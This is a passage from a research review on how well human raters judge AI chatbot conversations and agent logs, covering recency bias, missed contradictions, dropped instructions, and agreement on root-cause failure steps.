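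A bad reply does not always spoil the overall impression. In Siro and colleagues' film conversations, 43% of the replies that raters judged irrelevant came from conversations with a satisfactory overall rating. But these replies were film suggestions, and a user can easily ask for another. An assistant that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one reply deserves a low score even if its other replies are excellent.

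### What participants remember

Participants and outside raters may weight turns differently because only outside raters can reread a conversation. In Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), *What is wrong with you?*, outside raters judged each reply in conversations between real users and a voice assistant, and also rated each conversation overall. The average of the per-reply judgments correlated at 0.50 with the outside raters' overall ratings, but at only 0.16 with users' ratings of their own conversations.

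Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users may have forgotten earlier parts of a spoken conversation, while outside raters had a transcript. If so, users' overall ratings would mostly reflect the parts they still remembered, which would tend to be those near the end.

Forgetting is only one possible reason for the gap. The same person judged the individual replies and gave the outside rating, so a strict rater would have lowered both, and that alone would raise their correlation. Outside raters also read only text, so they missed the tone of voice. An automatic measure of how positive or negative users sounded had a correlation of 0.38 with users' own ratings, compared with 0.16 for outside judgments of the replies. Users may have rated how they felt, which may have depended on things a transcript does not record.

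Researchers could test the forgetting explanation with the data they already have. They could correlate users' overall ratings with the quality of the first and last thirds of each conversation separately, then do the same for the outside raters. If users forget the beginning, the first third should predict their ratings much less well than the last third, and the difference should be smaller for outside raters.

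### Is a heavily weighted ending a mistake?

A rater who is asked whether the assistant solved the user's problem should give the ending a lot of weight, because the last turn often shows the outcome when no earlier turn can. For example, an assistant might make three useless suggestions before arranging a refund, and the user still gets what they wanted. Or it might promise the refund early on and then say that it can't be paid, which leaves the user with nothing.

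Giving the ending the same weight would be a mistake when judging how well the assistant helped throughout the conversation. Three useless suggestions waste the user's time even if the fourth works. Developers who train a reward model on overall ratings may need to know about both the outcome and the wasted effort, but a rating dominated by the ending mostly reflects the outcome.

The last turn may contain no useful information. In an example from Gooding and Grefenstette, the assistant fails to identify a television episode, and the conversation ends with the user thanking the assistant and the assistant wishing them well. A rater who gives extra weight to this friendly goodbye is making an error. Studies of recency should therefore look at the last substantive turn as well as the last message.

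Endings are also unusual because users often choose them. Some users stop when they have what they need, and others leave because the last reply was poor. In Chu and colleagues' study, only the user could end the conversation. Outside raters' per-turn judgments predicted users' overall satisfaction better when the model also accounted for users' decisions to continue or stop. The last turn can therefore be strongly linked to the overall rating even if raters have no recency bias.

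An experiment could test whether an error's position biases raters by using a conversation in which the error matters equally wherever it appears. Researchers could write a conversation with five unrelated requests of equal importance, such as converting a measurement or translating a sentence. One reply would contain an error, and different raters would see that request and its reply at the beginning, middle or end. Raters should know that the order is random, so that they don't take a late error as a sign that the system is getting worse. Any difference between the average ratings would then come from position alone.

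Smaller effects take more raters to detect. Final ratings in Smith and colleagues' study had standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.3. With a standard deviation of 1, about 11 raters per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2-point difference in the opening example at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.2-point difference with the same probability would take about 390 raters per version.

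Another comparison could measure how much the last turn affects ratings because it reveals the outcome. Researchers could take conversations with a single goal and tell half of the raters beforehand whether the user reached it. If raters rely on the last turn mainly to learn the outcome, it should matter less to those who already know. Any remaining effect could come from recency or from the quality of the last reply, so the researchers would also need versions of each conversation that reach the same outcome with better and worse final replies.

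Both experiments should have some raters judge every turn and others judge only the whole conversation. If recency appears only when people rate each turn, Smith and colleagues' result may have little bearing on ordinary whole-conversation ratings. Running each experiment with fifty requests as well as five would show whether long conversations produce primacy instead of recency, as Hogarth and Einhorn expected.

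## Do raters notice contradictions and forgotten instructions?

Some faults, such as two conflicting delivery dates, lie in the link between messages that each look fine alone.

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, use separate labels for three faults of this kind. A chatbot makes a self-contradiction when it contradicts its own earlier message, and a partner contradiction when it contradicts or misremembers something the user said. A reply is redundant when it needlessly repeats information from earlier in the conversation.

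A fourth fault is dropping an instruction that should still apply. Suppose a user writes in her second message, "Please give all quantities in grams from now on." The assistant does so for eleven recipes, but the twelfth, for a cake, calls for two cups of flour. The recipe is correct and clearly written, so a rater who has forgotten the request has no reason to mark it down. The rater also needs to know whether the user changed her mind, because the cake recipe is not a fault if she had since written that cups are fine for baking.

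In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) define a persistent constraint as one that binds the assistant only until the user updates or revokes it. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a single request, but asking for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of a search sets a persistent constraint.

### Too many pairs to compare

A conversation with n assistant replies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of replies that could contradict each other. The conversations that Finch and colleagues analysed averaged about 15 chatbot replies. A conversation with 15 replies has 105 pairs, and one with 30 has 435. Each reply can also contradict any earlier user message, which adds 120 pairs in a 15-reply conversation if the user speaks first and the two alternate.

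Some contradictions involve three messages. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives the example of a family that always takes tropical holidays in winter and also enjoys skiing every winter. Both statements can be true, but they conflict once a third document adds that the family takes only one holiday a year. A conversation with fifteen replies contains 455 possible groups of three.

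Readers form a general picture of the conversation and notice when a new message conflicts with it. This is much faster than comparing every message with all the earlier ones, but it works only for details they still remember.

Comparing isolated pairs of messages would not be enough, because the meaning of a message often depends on the question before it. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that answers "Dogs, cats" when asked which animals it likes, and later says that it dislikes cats. Without the question, the two messages would not conflict. In another example, a chatbot says that it loves rice and then answers "I dislike!" to a question about noodles. Those two messages are consistent, but they sound contradictory without the question.

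*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested a program that compared every pair of sentences in short stories. The program flagged all the stories with a planted contradiction, but also more than 90% of the unaltered ones.

Contradictions can also be rare. Before building their dataset, Zheng and colleagues inspected 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots, averaging about 30 exchanges each, and found roughly one contradiction per conversation. Only 54% of these conflicted with an earlier message, which is about one for every two conversations, or for every 870 pairs of replies. Most of the others were contradictions within a single reply or cases where the chatbot confused its role with the user's. The true number may be higher, since the researchers could count only the contradictions they noticed.

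### Checking a contradiction is easier than finding one

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a collection of contradictory dialogues for training and testing automatic contradiction detectors. Crowd workers received part of an existing conversation between two people and added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something said earlier. They also marked the earlier messages involved. They produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues.

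Three other workers then checked about 6,300 of these dialogues. All three accepted the contradiction in 65% of cases, two in 19%, one in 8% and none in 8%. Nie and colleagues used only the unanimous cases to test their detectors.

The researchers infer from this checking that people can "swiftly identify" such contradictions, and that detectors are far behind. But the test data can't support the claim about people, because the researchers had already removed every contradiction that any of the three checkers rejected. People would appear to recognise every contradiction in the test set, however many they had missed earlier. Some of the rejected dialogues probably contained only weak contradictions, but the checkers may have overlooked the contradictions in others.

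The checkers also knew where to look, because they only had to decide whether the last message contradicted anything before it. If the speaker had written 15 messages, that would take at most 14 comparisons, instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair, and they had just read the message in question.

A rater who scores a 40-turn transcript for helpfulness has a much harder task. If the assistant's message at turn 23 contradicts its message at turn 5, nothing marks turn 23 as suspect, and the rater may not be looking for contradictions. Even a rater who feels briefly puzzled at turn 23 has 17 more turns to read before giving a score. People's success at confirming a contradiction in the final message doesn't show how often they would find one like this.

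DECODE also includes 764 conversations between people and chatbots. The participants marked contradictions themselves, which is closer to unaided detection, and three other people verified the marks. However, a contradiction that the participant missed might never have reached the verifiers. The best detector flagged roughly 1,180 chatbot replies, but people had marked only about 280 of them as contradictory. Nie and colleagues count the other 900 as false alarms. Most probably were, but asking people to check a sample would show whether participants had missed some real contradictions.

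Later datasets kept the two conflicting messages even closer together. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) present *CIDER*, a set of 27,180 Chinese dialogues, in *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them*. They had writers contradict a message from one of the last two exchanges without using simple negations. For example, after "I went to the supermarket yesterday", a speaker might say that they have stayed at home for the past four days. The conversations in *CDCONV* have only two exchanges, so the conflicting messages can't be far apart. Nie and colleagues inserted two unrelated messages between the conflicting ones in some dialogues, but they used these longer versions to test detectors instead of people.

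When people see both passages, they can agree almost completely on whether the two conflict. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a program proposed likely contradictions in artificial legal documents, and people judged whether each one was real. Agreement was 96% for contradictions within a document (kappa 0.91) and 95% for contradictions between two documents (kappa 0.83).

Checking can still take a long time. Annotators for *WikiContradict* (2024) started from inconsistencies that Wikipedia editors had already flagged, but still spent about 30 minutes on each, including extracting the conflicting passages, explaining the conflict and writing a question about it. Implied conflicts took longer.

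### How many contradictions do people find?

Sclar and colleagues directly compared checking a suspected contradiction with finding one. They used a language model to rewrite the rest of a short story as if a fact from its beginning were false, then joined the original beginning to the rewritten text. At least three people judged whether each suspected contradiction was real, and the researchers kept only the contradictions that a majority accepted.

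Nine undergraduates studying English then looked for contradictions without being shown where they were. They judged 50 stories, about half of them altered, and three people read each one. Stories in the full collection averaged 731 words, which takes an average adult about three minutes to read. The researchers allowed for about 15 minutes per story and offered a bonus for accuracy.

The students recognised that an altered story contained a contradiction 64% of the time. When they said a story contained one, they were right 84% of the time. They usually erred by overlooking details, which Sclar and colleagues think may reflect the limits of working memory. Disagreement about what counts as a contradiction is unlikely to explain most of the misses, because people who had been shown the contradictions had already accepted them.

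The 64% figure also overstates how often the students found the planted contradiction. Sclar and colleagues gave a stricter score that counted a correct answer only if the reader also pointed to at least one of the right sentences. Judging from their scores, the students did this for only about 48% of the altered stories. For another 16%, they correctly said there was an error but pointed to the wrong place. A project that only asks raters whether a transcript contains a contradiction would count these answers as correct.

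Raters of long conversations may do worse than readers of these stories, because a transcript can be many times longer and raters usually have other qualities to judge. But the subject matter could make contradictions easier to notice in conversations. Readers of fairy tales expect strange events, so they may excuse a conflict they would notice in a conversation about a refund.

Sclar and colleagues also prepared stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, but these provide no comparable test of how well people find contradictions. Checking them was so demanding and expensive that crowd workers checked only a third, and the paper's lead author checked the rest.

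Gokul and colleagues planted contradictions in sets of documents and gave 140 examples to two experts. The experts recognised 84 of the 100 contradictions that lay within one document or between two. The researchers rechecked the 16 misses and concluded that all were real contradictions. Every example contained a contradiction, so the test could not measure how often the experts would report one where there was none.

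The experts recognised only 17 of the 40 contradictions that depended on three documents. People may find these harder, but some of the 23 apparent misses may have been correct judgments. In one of the paper's examples, all three documents can be true. Two are identical descriptions of a painter, and the third says that he devotes his life to a single pursuit. The researchers re-examined the 16 misses on simpler contradictions but do not report re-examining these 23.

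None of these results shows how quickly raters get worse at detecting contradictions as the conflicting messages get further apart. Researchers could test this by keeping the contradictory message at turn 23 and placing the statement it contradicts at turn 21 in one version and turn 3 in another. They should ask some raters to look for contradictions and others only to score the conversation, to measure how much a warning helps.

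### Estimating what every rater missed

Because raters who overlook the same contradiction still agree, a project needs another way to estimate how many they missed.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many errors two raters missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

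Suppose rater A finds 12 errors in a set of transcripts and rater B finds 10, with 6 errors in common. B found 6 of A's 12 errors, or half. If B also found half of all the errors, B's 10 errors imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the raters found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so the estimate is that both missed 4.

The calculation assumes that the raters work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The second assumption is doubtful for conversations, because a contradiction between neighbouring messages is much easier to notice than one between turns 5 and 45. If both raters tend to miss the same errors, the estimated total is too low.

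Suppose a conversation contains 30 errors and two raters check it. Each rater has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious errors, but only a 10% chance of finding each of 20 distant ones. On average, each rater finds 11 errors, about 8.3 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6. Together, the raters find 13.7 errors on average, so the method estimates that they miss about one when they actually miss about 16.

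If the raters have different blind spots, the estimate will be too high. For example, one rater may read the first half of each transcript more carefully and the other the second half, so they find few errors in common. False alarms also raise the estimate when each rater makes different ones.

In Finch and colleagues' data, the estimate of how many contradictions raters missed depends heavily on how many of their marks were false alarms. Two sets of human labels for self-contradiction matched on 93.1% of 1,634 chatbot replies, but raters marked about 101 replies as contradictory in each set, and only about 45 were in both. If every mark was correct, capture-recapture gives a total of about 227 contradictory replies. The raters marked 157 between them, so they would have missed about 70. If half of the marks found in only one set were false alarms, the estimated total drops to about 118 and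 the number missed to about 17.

Researchers can improve the estimate by having a third person check the disputed marks before calculating it. The estimate would still leave out errors that nobody is likely to notice. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know how many there are, but the planted errors must be about as hard to find as natural ones.

### Does confident wording hide errors?

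Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive style makes people overlook errors. They told 2023 language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. The outputs were single replies, such as news summaries and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked which kinds of error each reply contained, and the researchers labelled 300 examples for each kind themselves to estimate the true rates.

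The table shows the error rate the crowd workers reported minus the rate the researchers reported, in percentage points. A negative number means that the workers reported fewer errors.

| Type of error | Cautious | Ordinary | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | −5.3 | −16.2 | −22.3 |
| Misrepresents information in the request | −7.9 | −10.6 | −16.9 |
| Repetition | −1.6 | −1.8 | −9.3 |
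| Self-contradiction | +0.7 | −1.7 | −1.4 |

When replies were worded assertively, workers missed more factual errors and more cases where the reply misrepresented the request. Misrepresenting the request is the closest equivalent in a single reply to misremembering what the user said. Workers also underreported repetition in assertive replies.

The difference for factual errors is partly due to how many errors the replies contained. According to the researchers' own labels, cautious replies had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowd workers reported more factual errors in the cautious replies, so the style seems to have misled them about which replies were more accurate.

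Assertiveness had no significant effect on the workers' estimates of self-contradiction, but this is weak evidence that raters notice contradictions in confident text. In an earlier part of the study, contradictions occurred in less than 1% of outputs, and at that frequency raters can miss every case and still report nearly the right rate.

Confident wording might have a stronger effect in long conversations. If an assistant writes "As we agreed, your flight leaves on Thursday", a rater may not look back and see that the user asked for Wednesday. Hosking and colleagues tested only single replies, so it is still unclear whether such phrases discourage people from checking earlier messages.

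Raters can also report contradictions that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a reply that a model had written for a different request. Workers marked these replies as self-contradictory more often, although being irrelevant did not make the replies more likely to contradict themselves. The researchers suspect that workers' poor general impression of a reply influenced their more specific judgments, as in the halo effect.

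Raters may catch errors they would otherwise miss in a smooth reply if they check each claim separately. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students label the claims in 227 chatbot replies that other people had already judged against source documents. The students could edit a list of claims that a language model had extracted. Their verdicts differed from the original labels for 26.4% of the replies, and in most of these cases they found something unverifiable that the original raters had accepted.

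The original raters did not necessarily miss errors in all of these replies. In 18 of the 52 replies that the students newly judged unverifiable, the problem was a subjective or uncertain statement, which the original instructions may have treated differently. The study also provides little evidence about contradictions, since only 8 of the 888 claims received that label.

### Instructions that stop being followed

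Current models can lose track of an instruction in ways that a rater could easily miss. Zhu and Yuan tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on conversations in which the user sets one lasting rule. They checked whether a reply 3 to 12 turns into the conversation both answered the latest request and obeyed the rule. Success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

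In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked in a separate copy of the conversation. So raters can't assume that an assistant is following an instruction just because it acknowledged the instruction or even repeated it later.

The later messages in these conversations also did little to remind raters of the instruction. Zhu and Yuan kept the user's follow-up questions on the same subject but avoided repeating the instruction's words. For example, after asking for exactly three bullet points in every reply, the user might ask about the advantages and disadvantages of several approaches. A rater who had forgotten the instruction would then find a longer answer natural.

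The researchers used computer checks and a language model to find failures, rather than relying on people. The computer checks could often determine whether a reply obeyed a rule about numbers or format. For other rules, the language model was given the conversation, the reply and a statement of the rule. Two trained people also labelled 80 replies as obeying or breaking a rule about the assistant's role or a logical condition. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.82. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show how many violations people would notice without being told which rule to check.

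Raters could make the task easier by first reading the user's messages and listing every lasting instruction, along with any later changes. They could then check each reply against the list, much as the benchmark *MultiChallenge* uses yes-or-no questions to test specific requirements. With 15 replies and three rules, this takes at most 45 checks, and raters don't have to remember an instruction from thirty messages earlier. A rule missing from the list would still go unchecked, so a second person should make a separate list before either starts rating.

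## How well do people judge the long records of AI agents?

AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, for example by searching the web, editing files or writing code. People read the transcript of what an agent did to decide whether it succeeded and, if not, which step caused the failure. They may have to compare steps that are even further apart than the turns of a conversation, because a mistake at step 70 may break an instruction from step 1 and cause damage only at step 220.

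### What an agent's record contains

A record usually starts with the task and the agent's instructions. Each step contains the input the agent received, the text it wrote (often including its reasoning), any call to a tool such as a search engine, and the tool's output. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a collection of failed runs, gives a six-step example about planning three days at Disney World. A planning agent divides up the task, a search agent looks up parks and then tickets, the planner drafts an itinerary, a third agent checks it, and the planner writes the recommendation. Someone looking for a mistake needs all six steps, including the first five, which the user can skip.

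Real records are much longer. The 1,140 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and the coding runs among them contain between 117,000 and 1.2 million characters. The longest is about 200,000 words, assuming six characters per word, including spaces.

Step counts from different collections are hard to compare. Runs of the Magentic-One system reach almost 80 steps in an earlier benchmark but average only about 29 calls to a language model. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, that benchmark splits the choice of which agent acts next into several steps.

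### Did the agent finish the task?

People agree well about whether an agent completed its task, even when the record is long. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students judged runs in which agents used office programs and websites on a desktop computer. The failed runs in the paper's benchmark averaged about 60 steps. Each task had a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a run was complete only if it met all of them.

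For three of the six models, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. The two students agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of these runs, depending on the model, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The kappas are more informative here because they correct for chance agreement. OpenCUA-72B succeeded at only about 5% of tasks, so two people would agree on about 90% of its runs by chance. Its kappa of 0.86 means the students mostly judged the same few runs successful.

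The three models were the weaker ones in the study, and near-successes by stronger agents may be harder to judge. The main text mentions these figures when describing the search for the cause of each failure, but the appendix shows they cover only whether the task was completed.

Completion is easier to judge because the final result often shows whether the agent succeeded. In one of the study's examples, an agent had to create five events in a shared online calendar and invite people to them, but it created all five in the computer's local calendar. An annotator can see the failure by opening the shared calendar, without reading the record.

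In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Everything before the error stays the same, and everything after it adjusts to the correction. To find the cause of a failure, annotators therefore have to imagine how a run that never happened would have gone. When several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

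### Where did the run go wrong?

Agreement is much lower on this question. For *LongRCA Bench*, computer science students labeled runs that they knew had failed. They named the role responsible for each failure, such as the planner or the agent that looks for hotels, and the root-cause step, which is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no later step repaired.

In the main stage, 294 runs received labels from more than one student, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and exactly the same step in 40.3%. The steps they named were within five steps of each other in only 50.3% of pairs, and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

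| Pairs of students | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 apart | More than 20 apart | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% | 5 |
| Named the same role | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% | 0 |
| Named different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% | 42 |

The 66.1% agreement on roles includes a good deal of chance agreement, because a run has few roles and some get the blame far more often than others. If the 294 runs resemble the full collection, two people assigning roles at random in the usual proportions would agree about 30% of the time, which would put kappa at roughly 0.5.

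One run from the collection shows why the exact step can be hard to find. A user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. The agent looking for accommodation mistook nightly prices for two-night totals and recorded a flat at $317 instead of $634. The planner built its budget on this figure, and a checking agent approved it. A managing agent later corrected a different sum in the same budget but not the price of the flat. With flights at $596, the trip cost $1,230 before food.

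The accommodation agent recorded five properties in a single output, which the log lists as steps 73 to 77. The official label is step 73, where the mistake first appears, but the flat in the final plan is at step 74. Two students who chose 73 and 74 would have found the same mistake and still disagreed on the exact step. But such near misses explain little of the overall disagreement, since only 31 of the 185 pairs that chose different steps were within five steps of each other.

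The students probably didn't read every record in full. They had machine-written summaries to guide them and typically spent 30 to 40 minutes per run. Travel planning made up 60% of the runs, and an average reader would need about 90 to 130 minutes to read a travel-planning record of medium length.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports higher agreement among three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. Before discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because alpha can only use runs that at least two people labelled, and the paper describes dividing the runs evenly among the three annotators.

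### Shorter and longer runs

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people agreed on the root-cause step, separately for shorter and longer runs. Its dataset, *TRAJERRBENCH*, has 400 customer-service runs averaging 29.3 steps and 86 coding runs averaging 119.7. Three people labelled each run, and they could see suggestions from three language models. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the shorter runs and 0.67 for the longer ones.

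Agreement on the longer runs would have been lower if Qi and colleagues had not excluded some of them. They started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 in which all three annotators chose different steps. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time, which means that all three agreed in about half of the runs and two of them agreed in the rest. Across all 110 runs, pairwise agreement was about 52%, and all three annotators agreed in about 39% of runs.

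Length may not be the main reason for the gap. Judging a code change takes different knowledge from judging whether an airline agent broke a booking rule. The annotators also knew exactly what had gone wrong at the end of each run, but this meant unmet database requirements in customer service and failed software tests in coding. A fairer test of length would compare short and long runs of the same kind of task.

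Qi and colleagues also ran a pilot study that shows how many candidate steps an annotator may have to choose between. Three computer science undergraduates checked all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs for errors of any kind. They unanimously marked 381 steps as errors, nearly eight per run. Their agreement on whether a step was an error was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54.

The undergraduates then judged what became of the 331 errors that were not the root cause. The agent later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. Kappa for these judgments was only 0.38. The paper says that a judgment counted only if all three people agreed, but the percentages cover all 331 errors, so the annotators presumably settled some disagreements afterwards. An annotator needs both kinds of judgment to find the root cause, first spotting the errors and then deciding which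 one the run never recovered from.

### Checking someone else's labels

Annotating a record takes a long time even when annotators aren't searching for a single cause. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with software engineering experience marked every error they found in 148 records of agents answering research questions or fixing software, and gave each error a category, evidence and a severity. This took about 30 minutes for a research record and 40 for a software record. Four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per record. The annotators did not check facts outside the record, such as whether a website said what the agent claimed.

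Reviewers checked 63 of the records and changed the labels on 5.6% of the steps in software records and 5.3% in research records. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement between annotators. But a reviewer who leaves a label unchanged has only found it acceptable, and might have chosen a different one if given an unlabeled record. Reviewers may also miss the same errors as the first annotator, because confirming an error is easier than finding one.

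The low percentages also depend on how many steps had no error to begin with. In *TRAIL*, 71% of steps had no error label, and each of those that a reviewer left blank counts as unchanged.

Suppose an annotator marks 30 of 100 steps as errors, and a reviewer changes five labels. A second annotator working alone might also have marked 30 steps, but only 18 of the same ones. The two annotators would agree on 76 steps, including 58 that neither marked, and kappa would be 0.43. The 5% revision rate doesn't rule out this level of agreement. Measuring independent agreement would require a second person to label some records without seeing the first person's work.

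### Does every failure have one cause?

The students agreed on the root-cause step in 40.3% of the runs in *LongRCA Bench*. If each run has exactly one correct step, two students can both be right only when they agree. If they were equally accurate and worked independently, each was therefore right in at most about 63% of runs, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. So either the students made many mistakes or many failures have more than one defensible answer.

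How well people judge these records depends partly on what they mean by the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 10, misses a chance to notice the mistake at step 30, and makes a non-refundable booking at step 40. Under the definition used by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the cause is step 10, because reading the price correctly there would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses the first step at which failure becomes inevitable, which is step 40. Two careful annotators could therefore choose steps that are 30 apart even if both read the record correctly.

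Even under one definition, several steps may count as the cause of a failure. Reading the price correctly at step 10 would have prevented the failure, and so would a proper check at step 30. Having annotators pick the earliest one makes their labels easier to compare, but step 10 is still not the only cause, and it may not be the best one to fix. A developer may find it easier to add a reliable price check than to prevent every misreading.

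Developers can test whether a step caused an agent's failure by changing that step and rerunning the agent from there. *DoVer* (2025) automates this and allows for several possible causes per run, because many failures can be fixed in more than one way. A single rerun isn't conclusive, since the agent may fail again for an unrelated reason.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that disagreement about what caused a failure often reflects legitimate differences in perspective. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 records, and explained what the agent should have done instead. All three marked the same step in 16.2% of cases, two did in 27.8%, and only one did in 56.1%. In one example, one analyst expects the agent to search the web first and counts its decision to write code as a failure, while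 another considers both approaches acceptable.

These percentages make the experts seem to disagree more than they did. When one expert marked a step, a given other expert had also marked it about 48% of the time. The percentages also don't show whether an expert who left a step unmarked considered it harmless or missed the problem. The experts spent an average of 31 minutes on records of about 33 steps, so they had time to read closely, but they also had to write an explanation for each failure they marked.

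There is some evidence that oversights contribute to disagreement. In a trial stage of *LongRCA Bench*, the students chose the same step in 24.7% of pairs, compared with 40.3% in the main stage. The definition of a root cause stayed the same between the stages, but the students improved how they searched long records and noted evidence. If the runs in both stages were equally difficult, better searching probably explains much of the rise in agreement.

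Two experts settled the remaining disagreements, and final checks removed only 60 of 1,200 runs for ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The experts evidently thought the rules gave one answer in most cases. But they may have chosen one of several defensible steps. Only one student labeled most runs in the main stage, so there was often no disagreement to alert the experts that another step was defensible.

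After two people have labelled a run independently, researchers could show each of them the step the other chose and the reason for it, then ask whether they had overlooked the problem or had considered it and decided against it. Some of the steps shown should be decoys with plausible but false explanations, because people may accept any reasonable-sounding account of a record they can't fully remember.

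## Is one overall score more reliable than many narrow questions?

Raters usually agree more about well-defined yes-or-no questions than about an overall score. But the questions take several times as long to answer, and someone has to combine the answers into a judgment of the whole conversation. Splitting a transcript into smaller pieces seems to improve agreement very little unless raters also know exactly what to look for.

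Researchers can divide the rating task in three ways. They can ask about separate qualities, such as relevance and empathy. They can ask about each reply instead of the whole conversation. Or they can replace scales with yes-or-no questions about observable behaviour, such as whether a reply contradicts an earlier one. Many researchers combine two or three of these changes, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

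### Four methods on the same conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared four rating methods on the same 400 text conversations between undergraduates and four chatbots, including BlenderBot 2. The conversations averaged 30 messages, most of them short. Paid outside raters from the annotation company SurgeHQ then rated the conversations.

| Method | What the rater does | Median time |
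|---|---|---|
| Overall scales | Scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 2.8 minutes |
| Comparisons | Picks the better of two conversations on the same eight qualities | 4.4 minutes per pair |
| Behaviour labels (ABC-Eval) | Marks whether each reply shows certain behaviours | 15.2 minutes |
| Per-turn scales | Scores each reply from 1 to 5 on the eight qualities | 19.9 minutes |

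The researchers began with 16 behaviours, which took 25.6 minutes per conversation, and kept the ones that worked best. The shorter list took 15.2 minutes.

A second worker rated 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs. Most behaviour labels had a higher Krippendorff's alpha than most of the scales and comparisons. The two kinds of scale and the comparisons were about equally reliable, which suggests that rating a conversation reply by reply doesn't raise agreement by itself. In a study by Ghazarian and colleagues, crowd workers rated how much they liked each reply in 119 typed conversations averaging eight turns. Alpha was 0.31, about the same as for an overall quality score in the ABC-Eval data.

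The next table compares related judgments. The values for scales and comparisons come from *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), a follow-up by the same team. The values for behaviour labels are calculated from the match rates that Finch, Paek and Choi published for 1,634 replies in 108 of the conversations.

| Quality | Behaviour labels, per reply | Overall scale | Comparison |
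|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself 0.41; contradicts the user 0.44; repeats itself needlessly 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Emotional understanding | Shows empathy 0.51; lacks empathy 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user 0.57; goes off topic 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Informativeness | Gets a fact wrong 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Overall quality | No equivalent | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Every behaviour label was more reliable than the matching overall scale, but the advantage was small for contradictions. Breaking "consistency" into precise questions gives raters a clearer definition, but they still have to remember or search the earlier messages. All of these alphas are below Krippendorff's old minimum of 0.67.

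The definitions may not explain the whole difference. Before labelling behaviours, workers practised on three specially written conversations, saw explanations of their mistakes, and had to pass a test on the third. The paper describes no such training for the scales or comparisons. Giving raters of "relevance" the same practice might have raised their agreement too.

The alphas also measure different kinds of agreement. Suppose two workers each mark one contradiction in a conversation with 15 replies, but choose different replies. They disagree about both replies but report the same rate of contradictions. Agreement about individual replies can therefore be lower than agreement about how often a chatbot contradicts itself. A fairer comparison would calculate each worker's rate for each conversation, then measure how well the rates match.

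A small pilot suggests that the number of questions a rater handles at once may affect agreement. In the first round, raters had three tasks with four to nine labels each and complained that this was too much to keep in mind. The researchers then split the labels into tasks of one to four. Among raters with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. But the first figure comes from only two conversations and the second from six different ones, so the rise could easily be due to chance or easier material.

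### What the extra time buys

Narrow questions can show where a system is weak. Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, using 32 conversations per chatbot, and counted how many of the six pairs differed significantly on each measure at the 5% level. Five pairs differed on the self-contradiction label, two on the overall consistency scale and one on the consistency comparison. Only one pair differed on the label for contradicting the user, possibly because the chatbots did this about equally often.

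These counts probably make the behaviour labels look better than they are. The researchers tested the labels as proportions of all replies, and the 32 conversations contain roughly 480 replies. If the test treated those replies as independent, it overstated the evidence, because a chatbot that contradicts itself once in a conversation may be more likely to do so again, and one worker's strictness affects every reply in a transcript.

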